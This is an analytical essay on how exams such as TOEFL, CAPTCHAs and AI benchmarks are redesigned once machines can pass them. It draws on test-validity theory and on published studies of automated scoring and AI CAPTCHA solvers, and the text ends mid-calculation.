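# How exams, CAPTCHAs and AI benchmarks are redesigned when machines can pass them

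## What a test is meant to measure, and what changes when a machine can pass it

A test consists of a task, a rule for scoring the result, and a conclusion drawn from the score. A teacher marks an essay and concludes that the pupil writes well. A website shows visitors some distorted letters and lets in those who type them correctly, on the assumption that they are human. An AI company runs a new model on several hundred mathematics problems and announces that the model can reason. In each case, the task stands in for something else. The website's owners, for example, use the distorted letters only to keep programs out. Psychologists call the ability or property that the task stands in for, such as writing skill or being human, the construct.

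Machines can now do many of the tasks that designers chose as stand-ins for what they wanted to measure. *Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which ChatGPT, a chatbot released in 2022, satisfactorily completed many assessed university tasks. Designers usually respond by changing the task, which may keep machines out but leave a test that measures something different from the old one. A machine can also pass a test that still works well for people who take it unaided. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary from the theory of testing, most of which is older than these machines.

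### Three kinds of test

In a test of people, such as a language exam or a coursework essay, a candidate can use a machine without the examiner knowing. The examiner marks the work as before but no longer knows whose skill it shows. In *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)*, Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe (2026) trace this problem to assessment's long-standing premise that submitted work can count as the student's own. Generative AI puts this premise in doubt because it can supply ideas and arguments as well as correct spelling. Realistic tasks don't prevent the problem. In their example, a student assigned a policy brief, which is something professionals write, can have AI select the sources, bring the positions together and draft the recommendations. The student can then hand in a good brief without having made any of the relevant decisions.

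A CAPTCHA is an automatic online test meant to let people through and stop programs. Here the machine takes the test itself, and any pass by a machine is an error. The test's usefulness depends on the human–machine gap, the difference between the pass rates of people and machines on the same task. Once programs pass as often as people do, the site's owners can't use a pass to tell whether a visitor is human, however well people perform.

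A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The machine is the intended test-taker, and researchers build the benchmark to detect its success. If a model gets nearly everything right, the benchmark seems to have done its job. It has also stopped separating the best models from one another, a condition researchers call saturation, so they want a new one. Saturation makes a benchmark less useful, but it does not imply that the old scores were wrong.

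One test can serve in more than one of these roles. When a model passes a professional exam, its developers may treat the result as a measurement of the model, while the examining board has to treat it as a warning that candidates could use a model to cheat. The developers' interpretation is less secure. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a 2025 position paper, argues that it depends on measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in people and in language models. Researchers can check this by fitting one statistical model to both groups' answers and comparing the parameters. In the paper's demonstration, which used a personality test, invariance did not hold.

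### Constructs, and how a test can miss them

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". It gives the example of an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety must also address rival explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with the Taylor Anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend.

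Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test's scores as measures of its construct. That support builds up from many partial results, and it can weaken when another plausible explanation for the scores appears, such as machine help. Someone else could always have written a good take-home essay, but ghostwriters cost money and relatives could not always write a good one. Chatbots make outside help a plausible explanation for almost any candidate's essay.

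CAPTCHAs differ from exams and AI benchmarks in having a criterion, an independent outcome against which to check the score. Cronbach and Meehl distinguished tests that have a criterion from those for which no available outcome is fully adequate. An employer, they remark, does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something he does care about. Similarly, a website uses distorted letters to find out whether a visitor is a program, not how well the visitor reads them. An investigator can in principle check whether each visitor is a program, so the designers may replace the letters with pictures or any other task that separates people from programs. No comparable fact settles how well a person writes or whether a model reasons, so replacing an exam task or a benchmark takes much more argument.

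In *Validity* (1989), Messick broadened construct validity to cover all the evidence about what scores mean, including the consequences of using them. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he restated this position for a wider audience and described two threats he thought were present in every assessment.

Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of the ability it is supposed to measure. A driving test in an empty car park shows whether a learner can steer, brake and reverse, but not whether they can drive in traffic.

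Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability being tested. It can make scores too low or too high. If a history paper uses needlessly dense prose, pupils who know the history but read poorly get marks that are too low. A musician who has already practised the piece set for a sight-reading exam gets a mark that is too high, because the performance doesn't show how well they sight-read. A machine-written essay is an extreme case of such irrelevant easiness. AI benchmarks have a similar problem called contamination, in which a model's training data includes the benchmark's questions or answers.

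A redesign aimed at one of these threats can easily make the other worse. Suppose a university replaces a three-week research essay with a ten-minute oral exam. Students can no longer use a machine, but the exam also leaves out most of the research, and nervous speakers now lose marks for being nervous. Dawson and colleagues treat cheating as one threat to validity among several, and warn that a technology which reduces cheating may leave the assessment less valid overall if it shuts some students out.

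People also disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. Messick's example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This might well be considered a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it was part of what American mathematics teachers had named "mathematical power", and so belonged in a test of that. Skill in getting good work out of an AI system raises the same dispute. Woodworth and colleagues would settle it by looking at what the assessor wants to claim. They argue that AI help prevents a test from measuring what a person can do unaided, but that some help may be compatible with other claims. That seems right, but it leaves open which claim a school or an employer ought to be making.

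### Validity as a property of a reading

Most theorists since Messick would say that validity belongs to an interpretation of a test's scores. The same scores can be interpreted in several ways, so the question of whether a test is valid is incomplete until the interpretation is specified. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this argument-based view into a working method. The tester first writes out the chain of inferences that leads from the performance to the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each inference.

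For an essay exam, the chain might start with the claim that the mark reflects the quality of the essay. The next claims are that the candidate would do about as well on another topic and another day, that the quality comes from the candidate's own skill, and that this skill will show outside the exam. The conclusion is that the university should admit the candidate. If the candidate uses a chatbot, the mark still reflects the quality of the essay, but that quality may not come from the candidate's own skill. The exam can therefore lose its validity for this purpose even if its wording stays the same, which fits Messick's description of validity as an evolving property that testers have to keep re-examining.

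For benchmarks, the chain tends to break at other links. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) finds a weakness in the first link, scoring. An automatic scorer may check only that a script runs or that a figure is correct, yet people then conclude that an AI agent is competent at, say, managing federal grants, though nobody has inspected all of its work. A later link, the sample of questions, can also be at fault. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of benchmarks that borrow from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The competition's setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

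In the same study, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that designers often leave the chain unexamined. Of the articles that introduced the benchmarks, 78.2% defined what was being measured, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as the use of real-world tasks. A designer who replaces a benchmark that lacks such evidence has no documented link between task and construct to carry over to the new version.

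Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) oppose the argument-based view. In *The Concept of Validity*, they hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They consider this simpler and theoretically better than an account based on interpretations and evidence. By their definition, a take-home essay measures writing skill to the extent that skill, rather than software, produces the differences in marks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a causal account of this type and Kane's as complementary, since one concerns what validity is and the other how to establish it. Under either account, anyone redesigning a test has much the same practical task of finding out what produces the scores. The argument-based view has one advantage here, because it allows the same marks to support one conclusion but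 not another, which often happens when test-takers have machine help.

### A hundred essays

Suppose that 100 candidates write an essay at home and examiners mark it out of 10. Twenty candidates hand in machine-written essays, which earn 8 each, and none of the twenty could have written anything so good. Of the other 80, who work unaided, 15 earn 8 or more. The examiners now have 35 essays with a mark of at least 8, and the mark reflects the candidate's own skill in 15 of them:

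15 / (15 + 20) = 15/35 ≈ 43%

Had the twenty written their own essays and fallen short of 8, the figure would have been 15 out of 15.

The examiners marked every script correctly. All 35 essays that reached the threshold are good, but 20 of the candidates who submitted them do not write well. The more machine-written essays reach the threshold, the less reliably the mark identifies good writers. With five such essays, 75% of the passing scripts would come from candidates who write well, and with fifteen, half would. Where good unaided writers are scarcer, fewer machine-written essays are needed to lower the share by the same amount.

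Raising the threshold to 9 would exclude all twenty, along with any honest candidate who earned exactly 8, but it would work only until a better model wrote essays worth 9. Supervision is more durable. The board could move the exam into a hall where no one can reach a chatbot. If nerves or an unfamiliar keyboard then pushed 3 of the 15 good writers below 8, all 12 high marks would be the candidates' own, but the board would miss a fifth of the people it was looking for. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the marks are for, and a board that licenses nurses would probably accept it.

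The board might instead let candidates keep writing the essay at home, allow them to use the machine, and claim only that high scorers can produce a good essay with the tools available. That claim needs its own evidence. Woodworth and colleagues insist that nobody may assume assisted and unassisted scores mean the same thing. If all 100 candidates used the same model and handed in what it wrote, all might earn 8, and the exam would no longer distinguish between them.

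### Four responses and three disagreements

Some designers replace the task with a different or harder one and still claim to test the same ability. Others build the test from tasks that people still do better than machines. Others keep the task but control the conditions under which people do it. Some change the ability being tested to include working with AI.

People who favour these responses disagree about what a machine's pass shows. It could mean that the task never captured the construct, that the machine has the ability, or only that candidates can now get help. They also disagree about whether choosing tasks because machines fail them distorts the scores, since machines can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the construct. And they disagree about whether the old and new versions of a test agree closely enough for anyone to compare their results, if necessary by linking, which puts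 the two sets of scores on a common scale. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out in 1955 that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, the result cannot show whether the fault lies in one test, in the other, or in the way the investigators formulated the construct.

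## Replacing exam tasks while claiming to test the same ability

Test publishers who replace a task usually justify the change by arguing that any exam is only a sample. No exam can cover all the writing a student will do at university, so it collects a little writing and uses it to predict the rest. Larry Davis, director of research at ETS, the American organisation that runs the TOEFL English test, makes this argument in an ETS interview, *Building a Fair Measure of English Writing Skills* (2026). He says that whether the sample takes ten minutes or two hours, it is a small part of what a person writes, so "the game is really about prediction". On this view, a publisher may replace a task as long as the new one supports the same conclusions about a candidate's ability.

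The argument is reasonable, but the publisher still has to show that the conclusions stay the same. Timed essays are the best example of how publishers have tried to do this. Computer programs had exposed a weakness in these essays years before chatbots could write them.

### What automated scoring rewards

Large testing organisations have long used software to mark essays, usually alongside human raters. The developers first have people mark a large set of essays. Software then measures whatever it can count in each one, such as its length, the variety of its sentences and the number of grammatical errors, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the human marks. In a linear regression, the simplest version, the predicted mark is

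mark = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where each x is a measured feature and each w is its weight. With the weights fixed, the program can mark an essay that no one has read.

*TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the features that ETS's current engine uses to mark writing. Under the marking guide for the email task, human raters look for elaboration that supports the email's purpose. The engine's corresponding features include the number of sentences, the coherence of the text and its similarity to the question. Its features for politeness include modal verbs and hedging words. A teacher would care little about most of these features in themselves, but in ordinary writing they tend to accompany qualities that a teacher does care about. On a sample of 1,914 written responses, the engine's marks correlated at 0.86 with the average of two human raters'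 marks, while the two raters' marks correlated with each other at 0.85.

The comparison slightly favors the engine, because the average of two raters is more reliable than either rater alone. If a third person agreed with the first two as well as they agree with each other, that person's marks would correlate with their average at about 0.88. The gap is wider in speaking, where the engine's correlation is 0.89 and the expected figure for a third person is 0.97. The engine still does well on the answers that people normally give, but these correlations don't show how it would score a text that had all the right features and no meaning.

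In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, and a group of students from MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. It turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical, ornate nonsense. A commercial scoring program gave one essay, on privacy, 5.4 out of 6. ETS's online practice service for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, gave another the full 6.

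ETS replied that a human rater also marked every essay on the real GRE and would have noticed the nonsense. In 2018 Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor described a filter they had built for ETS's engine to flag BABEL essays. The same year Nitin Madnani, a researcher at ETS, told the American broadcaster NPR that anyone clever enough to include all the features the engine scores is simply writing well. This is partly plausible for a human candidate, but it can't be right about BABEL, whose essays have those features and are meaningless. The filter targets one generator and doesn't change the features the engine scores. A candidate can't take BABEL into an exam room, but can still memorise long words and all-purpose transitions that work on the engine in the same way.

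BABEL's essays were bad, but the engine scored them highly, so the first inference in Kane's chain, from the essay to the mark, failed. Better scoring could fix that, but it would not help with chatbots, which put a later inference in doubt.

### The essay's retreat from the SAT, GMAT and GRE

Three large American admissions tests have cut back their essays since 2021. None of their publishers gave AI as a reason.

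The College Board added an essay to the SAT, its test for college applicants, in 2005 and made it optional in 2016. In January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released, it announced that it would drop the essay, except in some states that use the SAT as a school test. It said that it wanted to reduce demands on students, who had other ways to show that they could write an essay, and that the pandemic had sped up a change already under way. It also said that the SAT would still measure writing and editing skills, which the test does through multiple-choice questions.

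The publisher of the GMAT, a business school admissions test, dropped the essay when it introduced a shorter edition in late 2023. It presented the new edition as quicker and more closely focused on the skills that business schools want. In September 2023, ETS cut the GRE from nearly four hours to under two and removed the essay in which candidates criticised an argument, leaving one essay. ETS said it wanted to save test-takers time and improve their experience.

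These changes leave the publishers with different things to prove. The GMAT's publisher no longer reports a writing score, so it doesn't have to show that the score still means the same thing. ETS still reports a GRE score for analytical writing, now based on one essay instead of two. The College Board makes the boldest claim, because choosing the best version of someone else's sentence is very different from composing an essay. TOEFL is a better case to study closely, because ETS has replaced its writing tasks twice in three years and published much of its reasoning.

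### From an essay to a discussion post

Universities use TOEFL to decide whether applicants' English is good enough for university study. Until July 2023 its writing section had two tasks. In the integrated task, candidates read a passage, listened to a short lecture on the same subject and explained how the two related. In the independent task, they had 30 minutes to write an essay on a question of opinion, such as whether to allow television advertising aimed at very young children.

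ETS kept the integrated task and replaced the essay with a post in an online class discussion. The candidate reads a question from a professor and two short replies from other students, then has ten minutes to write their own view in at least 100 words. *A Comparison of Two TOEFL® Writing Tasks* (Davis and Norris, 2023) tested whether this changed what the scores meant. Its sample was 242 people who had taken both the old TOEFL and TOEFL Essentials, a shorter ETS test that already included the discussion post. Most had taken the two tests within 90 days of each other.

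The average marks were almost the same, at 3.62 out of 5 for the essay and 3.66 for the post. Half the candidates got the same mark on both tasks, and for 93% the two marks were within one point of each other. But nearly everyone scored 3, 4 or 5, so even pairing the marks at random would have put about 77% within a point.

The correlation between the two marks is more informative. It was 0.61 when one human rater marked each text and 0.65 for the official scores. Davis and Norris point out that the narrow range of marks and the imprecision of a single rater both lower such correlations. They did not design the study to measure how closely the marks for two of the old essays by the same person would correlate. If that correlation were also about 0.65, the post would be as good a substitute for an essay as another essay.

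They also compared the texts and found that the essays and posts had similar sentence length, grammatical accuracy and range of vocabulary. The essays averaged 341 words and the posts 127, but the writers were slightly faster on the post, writing 127 words in ten minutes compared with 114 on the essay. The essays also arranged ideas in a more complex way. On a measure of how the ideas in a text connect, the best-connected idea in an essay had 48 links on average, compared with 28 in a post. Davis and Norris concede that it is still unclear whether such a short task can show how well someone organises a long chain of reasoning.

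Finally, they estimated the effect on candidates' levels in the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which divides language proficiency into six levels from A1 to C2. When the post replaced the essay, 78% of a subgroup of 167 people stayed at the same level for writing. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the calculation used the same integrated-task score for each person in both versions. This is decent preliminary evidence because the two tasks ask for the same kind of writing, the same people did both, and the researchers said where the shorter one might fall short.

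### Scrambled sentences, an email and repetition

ETS made much larger changes to the test in January 2026. It removed the integrated writing task and all four speaking tasks, three of which had asked candidates to respond to something they had read or heard.

| | Until July 2023 | July 2023 to January 2026 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Summary of a reading and a lecture (20 minutes); opinion essay (30 minutes) | Summary of a reading and a lecture (20 minutes); discussion post (10 minutes) | Ten scrambled sentences; email (7 minutes); discussion post (10 minutes) |
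| Speaking | One opinion task; three tasks based on reading or listening | The same | Seven sentences to repeat; four interview questions |

In "Build a Sentence", candidates put scrambled words into the right order. In the email task, they might recommend something, invite someone or propose a solution to a problem. The speaking section begins with "Listen and Repeat", in which they repeat sentences of increasing length exactly as they hear them. They then answer a recorded interviewer's questions, first about their own experience and later about their opinions.

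The simpler tasks supply at least half of the raw points in both writing and speaking. In writing, each correctly ordered sentence earns one point, and the email and the post earn up to five each, so unscrambling sentences supplies 10 of the 20 raw points. In speaking, repetition supplies 35 of the 55.

The sampling argument fits the 2023 change better than this one. Discussion posts and emails are samples of student writing, but students don't normally unscramble sentences or repeat them word for word to a computer. ETS instead defends these tasks as predictors of how well people use English. Manna and colleagues describe a hybrid construct that combines communication with a few "foundational" skills, chosen because research had found them highly predictive of general proficiency. Knowledge of word order, for example, predicts how well people write in a second language.

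ETS also argues in *Inside the TOEFL iBT Updates* (2026) that many short, varied tasks give more reliable scores than a single long essay. It imagines a writing test with only one hour-long essay, marked from 1 to 5. Such a test might look authentic, but it would show only one kind of writing, allow only five possible scores and put a good writer at a disadvantage if they drew an unlucky topic. This criticism of the single essay is fair, and ETS's field-test data for the new sections support it, with reliability estimates of 0.87 for writing and 0.94 for speaking on a scale from 0 to 1.

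A test's scores can be reliable and predict well while it remains unclear what they mean. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary test could predict sweaty palms well enough without anyone knowing what else it measured. Coaching is also a bigger problem for a task that only predicts an ability than for one that samples it. Months of practice at summarising lectures will probably improve a skill that universities require, but practice at unscrambling sentences may mainly improve unscrambling, which raises the score without improving the writing it was supposed to predict. Davis himself asks whether preparing for a task improves people's English or just teaches them "to jump through hoops".

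### The reasons ETS gave

ETS's own account gives little support for reading the two redesigns as a response to ChatGPT, though both came after it. In its press release *TOEFL iBT® Enhancements Debuting July 2023* (2023), ETS said it wanted to create the best possible experience for test-takers. It cut the test from three hours to under two and called the discussion post "more modern". ETS Global, its international arm, advertised the shortened test as the shortest of the commonly taken English tests.

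Davis gives more substantial reasons. University writing had come to include more short, conversational forms since ETS began developing that version of the test in the 1990s. The old section took about an hour to collect only two pieces of writing. The essay question didn't specify a reader or situation, so raters tended to reward an academic style over a colloquial one without a principled basis.

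For the 2026 version, Manna and colleagues cite market research from late 2020 and early 2021, which covered 7,200 test-takers and nearly 250 people at institutions that use the scores. The research found a need for an affordable test that was convenient to access. The designers also had to deliver scores within 72 hours. The stated reasons for the new version thus include speed and cost, as well as the wish to cover both everyday and academic English.

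Memorised answers come up only indirectly. Davis and Norris mention the criticism that the old essay encouraged "mechanistic practice" of a standard five-paragraph form, which is close to a complaint about memorised templates but is about teaching, not cheating. Security gets somewhat more attention. On its web page *TOEFL® Research Program*, ETS promises a "safer, smarter, and stronger assessment" and lists, among the research behind the new design, a chapter partly about the security of tests taken at home. But ETS does not say it chose any particular writing task because it is harder to cheat on.

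The dates also suggest that the new tasks were not designed in response to chatbots. All of them came from the development of TOEFL Essentials, which ETS launched in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. ETS decided later to move them into the main test, and chatbots may have influenced that decision, but ETS has not said so. Its technical manual mentions AI mainly as a tool for marking answers and monitoring candidates.

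The new tasks offer little protection against chatbots, which can unscramble ten sentences or write a polite email in seconds. For candidates who take the test at home, ETS relies on live proctors, a second camera and software that stops them from opening other programs. ETS therefore uses two of the four responses, replacing the tasks and controlling how people take them, for different reasons.

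### What ETS's evidence covers

ETS's best published figures for the 2026 tasks are for speaking. ETS cites research by Daniel Isbell and Dustin Crowther at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, who compared scores on the two new speaking tasks, sentence repetition and an interview, with performance on two classroom-style speaking tasks. Sentence repetition scores had a correlation of 0.84 with each classroom-style task, and interview scores had correlations of 0.83 to 0.85.

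These correlations are high. People who can accurately repeat long English sentences generally speak well in class, which is a reason not to dismiss the repetition task for looking artificial.

But the figures cover only speaking, and ETS gives no equivalent for the new writing tasks. They also compare the new tasks with the classroom rather than with the old TOEFL, so they can't show that the new scores rank candidates as the old ones did. A correlation of 0.84 means that the two measures share about 71% of their variance (0.84² ≈ 0.71), so many candidates could still do noticeably better on one than on the other.

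Repetition predicts classroom speaking as well as an interview does, which is odd because the interview is much more like classroom speaking. The most likely explanation is that all these tasks depend heavily on general proficiency in English. In a group that ranges from near-beginners to fluent speakers, almost any sensible measure of English will correlate strongly with almost any other. The harder question for an admissions office is whether the test can distinguish fairly good speakers who can build an argument aloud from those who can't. The correlations can't settle this because ETS's article gives neither the number of speakers in the study nor their range of ability.

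The second piece of evidence is a method for converting scores. The old test reported each section from 0 to 30, and the new one reports bands from 1 to 6 in half-steps. *A banded score scale for the TOEFL iBT test* (Papageorgiou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how ETS linked the two. For reading and listening, 5,744 people answered both old and new types of question, and ETS used questions with known difficulty on the old scale to place the new ones on it. The link is direct, but ETS collected the data for TOEFL Essentials, not from people taking the 2026 test.

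Writing and speaking have no such link. ETS had matched the old scores to CEFR levels in 2015. For the new tasks, language experts compared portfolios of candidates' answers with the CEFR's descriptions and decided the lowest score that fitted each level. ETS then used the CEFR levels to link the old scores to the new ones. An old writing score of 17 and a new band of 4 each mark the start of level B2, so the conversion table lists them as equivalent.

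This is a practical way to give universities a table they need, and Papageorgiou and colleagues acknowledge that the link is indirect. The table isn't evidence that the two writing sections measure the same thing, because the method would have produced a table even if the sections ranked the same people quite differently. One could match a test of essay writing and a test of letter writing to the CEFR in the same way.

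Papageorgiou and colleagues nevertheless write that the 2026 updates aimed to capture "the same underlying construct of academic language ability". Three of them had also worked on the technical manual six months earlier, which describes the test as a measure of foundational skills and communication in both academic and daily life. The two descriptions overlap but differ. ETS organises its validity evidence around Kane's chain of inferences. According to the manual, by October 2025 ETS had mainly examined the early links, such as whether the tasks suit the intended construct and whether raters and scoring engines can mark them consistently. It had not yet investigated most of the later links, including whether scores reflect performance at university. Isbell and Crowther's study fills part of that gap for speaking.

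### The objection from IELTS

The most detailed criticism of the new TOEFL comes from its main competitor, IELTS, which published *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren and Blackhurst, 2026) in February. The report concludes that the redesign is a "substantial construct shift" and warns universities not to rely on the old tables for converting scores between the tests. Many universities accept either test, so IELTS gains if they come to distrust TOEFL's scores. The report analyzes documents and sample questions but has no scores from people who took both versions. Its argument therefore depends on what the tasks require, and the writing section is a good place to test it.

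Ren and Blackhurst's main point is that the test no longer asks candidates to write from sources, which they call arguably the most consequential kind of writing for university study. The old integrated task required candidates to select points from a lecture, relate them to a reading and write 150 to 225 words. ETS's manual confirms that the test no longer includes such a task. The new discussion post requires candidates to read only a question and two brief replies. ETS itself says that an admissions test must include the integrated use of skills, such as reading followed by writing, and the new section barely meets that standard.

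The same criticism would apply to IELTS, however. Its academic writing test asks candidates to describe a chart, graph or table and then write an opinion essay, and neither task involves combining information from several texts. If source-based writing is as important as Ren and Blackhurst suggest, that is a good reason to doubt that old and new TOEFL writing scores mean the same thing, but not a reason to prefer IELTS.

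Their second argument is that Build a Sentence tests sentence-level grammar but none of the planning or organising that longer writing demands. ETS's own researchers, Davis and Norris, had made a similar point in 2023, when they wrote that it was "dubious" how far sentence-level tasks could tap the composing and editing involved in academic writing. Less than three years later, such a task supplied half the raw points in the writing section. ETS can still reply that the task predicts writing ability without resembling it, but to support this it needs figures for writing like those it has for speaking. Its research page lists a study of the discussion post and others on sentence repetition and filling in missing letters, but none devoted to Build a Sentence or the email. *Second Language Writing Processes in the TOEFL iBT® Test* (Hsieh and Ohta, 2026) used eye-tracking and keystroke records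 to examine how people write, but again for the discussion post, the one writing task that had not changed.

The argument about the email is more speculative. The sample question tells candidates to write as much as they can, which is poor advice for an email, and the scoring engine counts sentences. Ren and Blackhurst infer that a candidate could gain marks by padding, which is a reasonable suspicion after BABEL. But the engine also measures other things, and human raters take over when the engine's confidence in a score is low. To test the inference, someone would have to submit padded emails and see what marks they got, as Perelman did with his essays.

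The report overstates its case in places. The concern that candidates will now prepare superficially for the reading section relies on social-media commentary, and the report criticises a speaking task, reading sentences aloud, that is not in the 2026 test. When Ren and Blackhurst compare the writing tasks' marking criteria, they call the change in skills "modest", a milder word than they use in their summary. The summary covers all four sections, so both statements can be true, but someone who read only the summary would get a stronger impression of the change than the writing analysis supports.

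Ren and Blackhurst are right that the new writing section leaves out something the old one tested, and that saying both measure a common construct hides this. They have not shown that this omission changes many candidates' results. People who write well from sources may also unscramble sentences quickly and write good emails, in which case the rankings would hardly change. To find out, ETS would have to give both versions of the writing section to the same candidates, as Davis and Norris did for the essay and the post.

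Their warning about conversion tables is sound either way, because the earlier tables linking TOEFL to IELTS rest on a version of TOEFL that ETS has withdrawn. A university that used to require 24 in TOEFL writing can now look up the equivalent and require band 5. Applicants who scored 24 in 2025 had to write a summary of a lecture and a reading, but applicants with band 5 in 2026 have not, so the university will have to find out in some other way whether they can.

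## Testing what people do better than machines

ETS had to argue that scrambled sentences and emails reveal the same ability as an essay. A website owner can replace one CAPTCHA with another without making such an argument, because any task works if people can do it and programs can't. Designers who take this view look for any task that people do better than machines.

For more than twenty years, CAPTCHA designers have had to keep looking for tasks that people do better than machines, because programs keep catching up. The theory behind CAPTCHAs allowed for this from the start.

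### An unsolved problem as a lock

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, used this poll to show why websites needed a test that people pass and programs fail.

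Von Ahn and colleagues conceded that nobody could prove a CAPTCHA secure against all programs, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is a program that can pass it. They therefore borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that nobody can quickly factor very large numbers, then show that breaking a code would require doing so. Von Ahn's group similarly assumed that no current program could solve a particular AI problem, and required that breaking the CAPTCHA would amount to solving that problem.

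Under their definition, at least a proportion α of people must each pass with a probability above β, and any program that passes with a probability above η must provide a way to solve an AI problem that researchers agree is hard. The designer must also publish the code, so that only the random choice behind each puzzle is hidden from an attacker. Without this rule, someone could beat the test by getting hold of a secret list of answers, without advancing AI research.

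The definition supports what they called a win-win argument. Until someone breaks a CAPTCHA, websites can use it to tell people from programs, and whoever breaks it has solved a useful problem. *Up to the Challenge*, an early article on the puzzles, quotes von Ahn as hoping people would try to break them "because we want people to do good AI".

A CAPTCHA can also be useful even if everyone expects it to fail eventually. It only has to resist programs while a visitor answers, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. If a new program solves the current puzzle, the site can switch to another, and the program can't undo the site's earlier decisions.

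The gap between people and programs does not have to be large, because the site can set several puzzles. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its success to 1%. People also fail more often when they have to pass twice, so the general version sets m puzzles and admits anyone who passes more than k of them. If people pass each puzzle with probability β and the best program with probability η, the number of puzzles needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², so halving the gap can quadruple the number each visitor must attempt.

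### How each generation ended

The early puzzles showed distorted words that text-reading software could not make out. Yahoo used one called Gimpy to stop programs from signing up for email accounts. Jitendra Malik, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his doctoral student Greg Mori soon wrote a program that could solve it. Their paper appeared in the same year as the formal definition.

Distorted text remained a workable test for some time. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues found a second use for it in *reCAPTCHA*. They showed visitors words from scanned books that text-recognition software had failed to read, so people who proved they were human also helped to digitise the books. The gap in reading between people and machines has since closed. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, gave text puzzles to eight AI models, and four of them solved every one.

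Google acquired reCAPTCHA in 2009 and later asked visitors to pick out traffic lights or motorcycles from a grid of street photographs. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* reports that in 2016 researchers solved these grids about 70% of the time with cheap software, and that by 2024 a model built by Andreas Plesner and his colleagues at ETH Zurich solved them 100% of the time. A tool that United Nations University described in 2026 solves them in two or three seconds.

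Designers then turned to small logic puzzles, such as rotating an object or matching icons. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models from OpenAI and Google in late 2025, passed every Select Animal puzzle. Models passed 80% to 90% of Bingo puzzles, in which the solver swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row. People pass 93.3% of the puzzles in the wider collection that includes Bingo, according to a comparison of CAPTCHA studies in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), so little of the gap between people and models remains.

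The switching strategy became much less effective at about the same time. It had worked because developers usually trained each solving program on one kind of puzzle, so a CAPTCHA company could easily change the puzzle and force attackers to start again. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025), Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented a solver built on a general model that handles both pictures and text. It passed 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 types without being adapted to them. In a 30-day trial on CAPTCHAs in actual use, it passed 70.6% of challenges it had not seen before, so a new puzzle now has to defeat general models from the day it is introduced.

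This also weakens the win-win argument. Mori and Malik had to advance computer vision to read Yahoo's letters, but Teoh and colleagues broke CAPTCHAs with models that companies had already built for other purposes, so their success was a side effect of earlier progress.

### Next-Gen CAPTCHAs

Liu and colleagues responded by looking for tasks that AI agents able to see and click on web pages still do badly. They designed 27 families of puzzles, dropping candidates that a test model passed too often. Scripts generate the puzzles and answers for 25 of the families, so a site could have as many new puzzles as it needed. Each family targets at least one of five weaknesses in the agents.

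| What agents do badly | Example |
|---|---|
| Working out a scene from reflections, shadows and layers | Find the pictures that do not match an object's reflection |
| Combining evidence over time | Choose the clips whose moving dots show the same solid shape |
| Getting exact quantities right | Count the holes in a set of shapes |
| Keeping track of intermediate steps | Choose the cube that a flat pattern folds into |
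| Turning a decision into the right action | Drag pieces into place to complete a jigsaw |

People passed the puzzles 98.8% of the time and took 31 seconds on average. Six AI models attempted them in a real browser, all using the same control software. GPT-5.2 did best at 5.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 3.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.0%. The other three passed 1.3% of the time or less.

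A pass rate of 5.9% does not keep a program out if it can try again. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the average number of attempts per success is

1 / 0.059 ≈ 17

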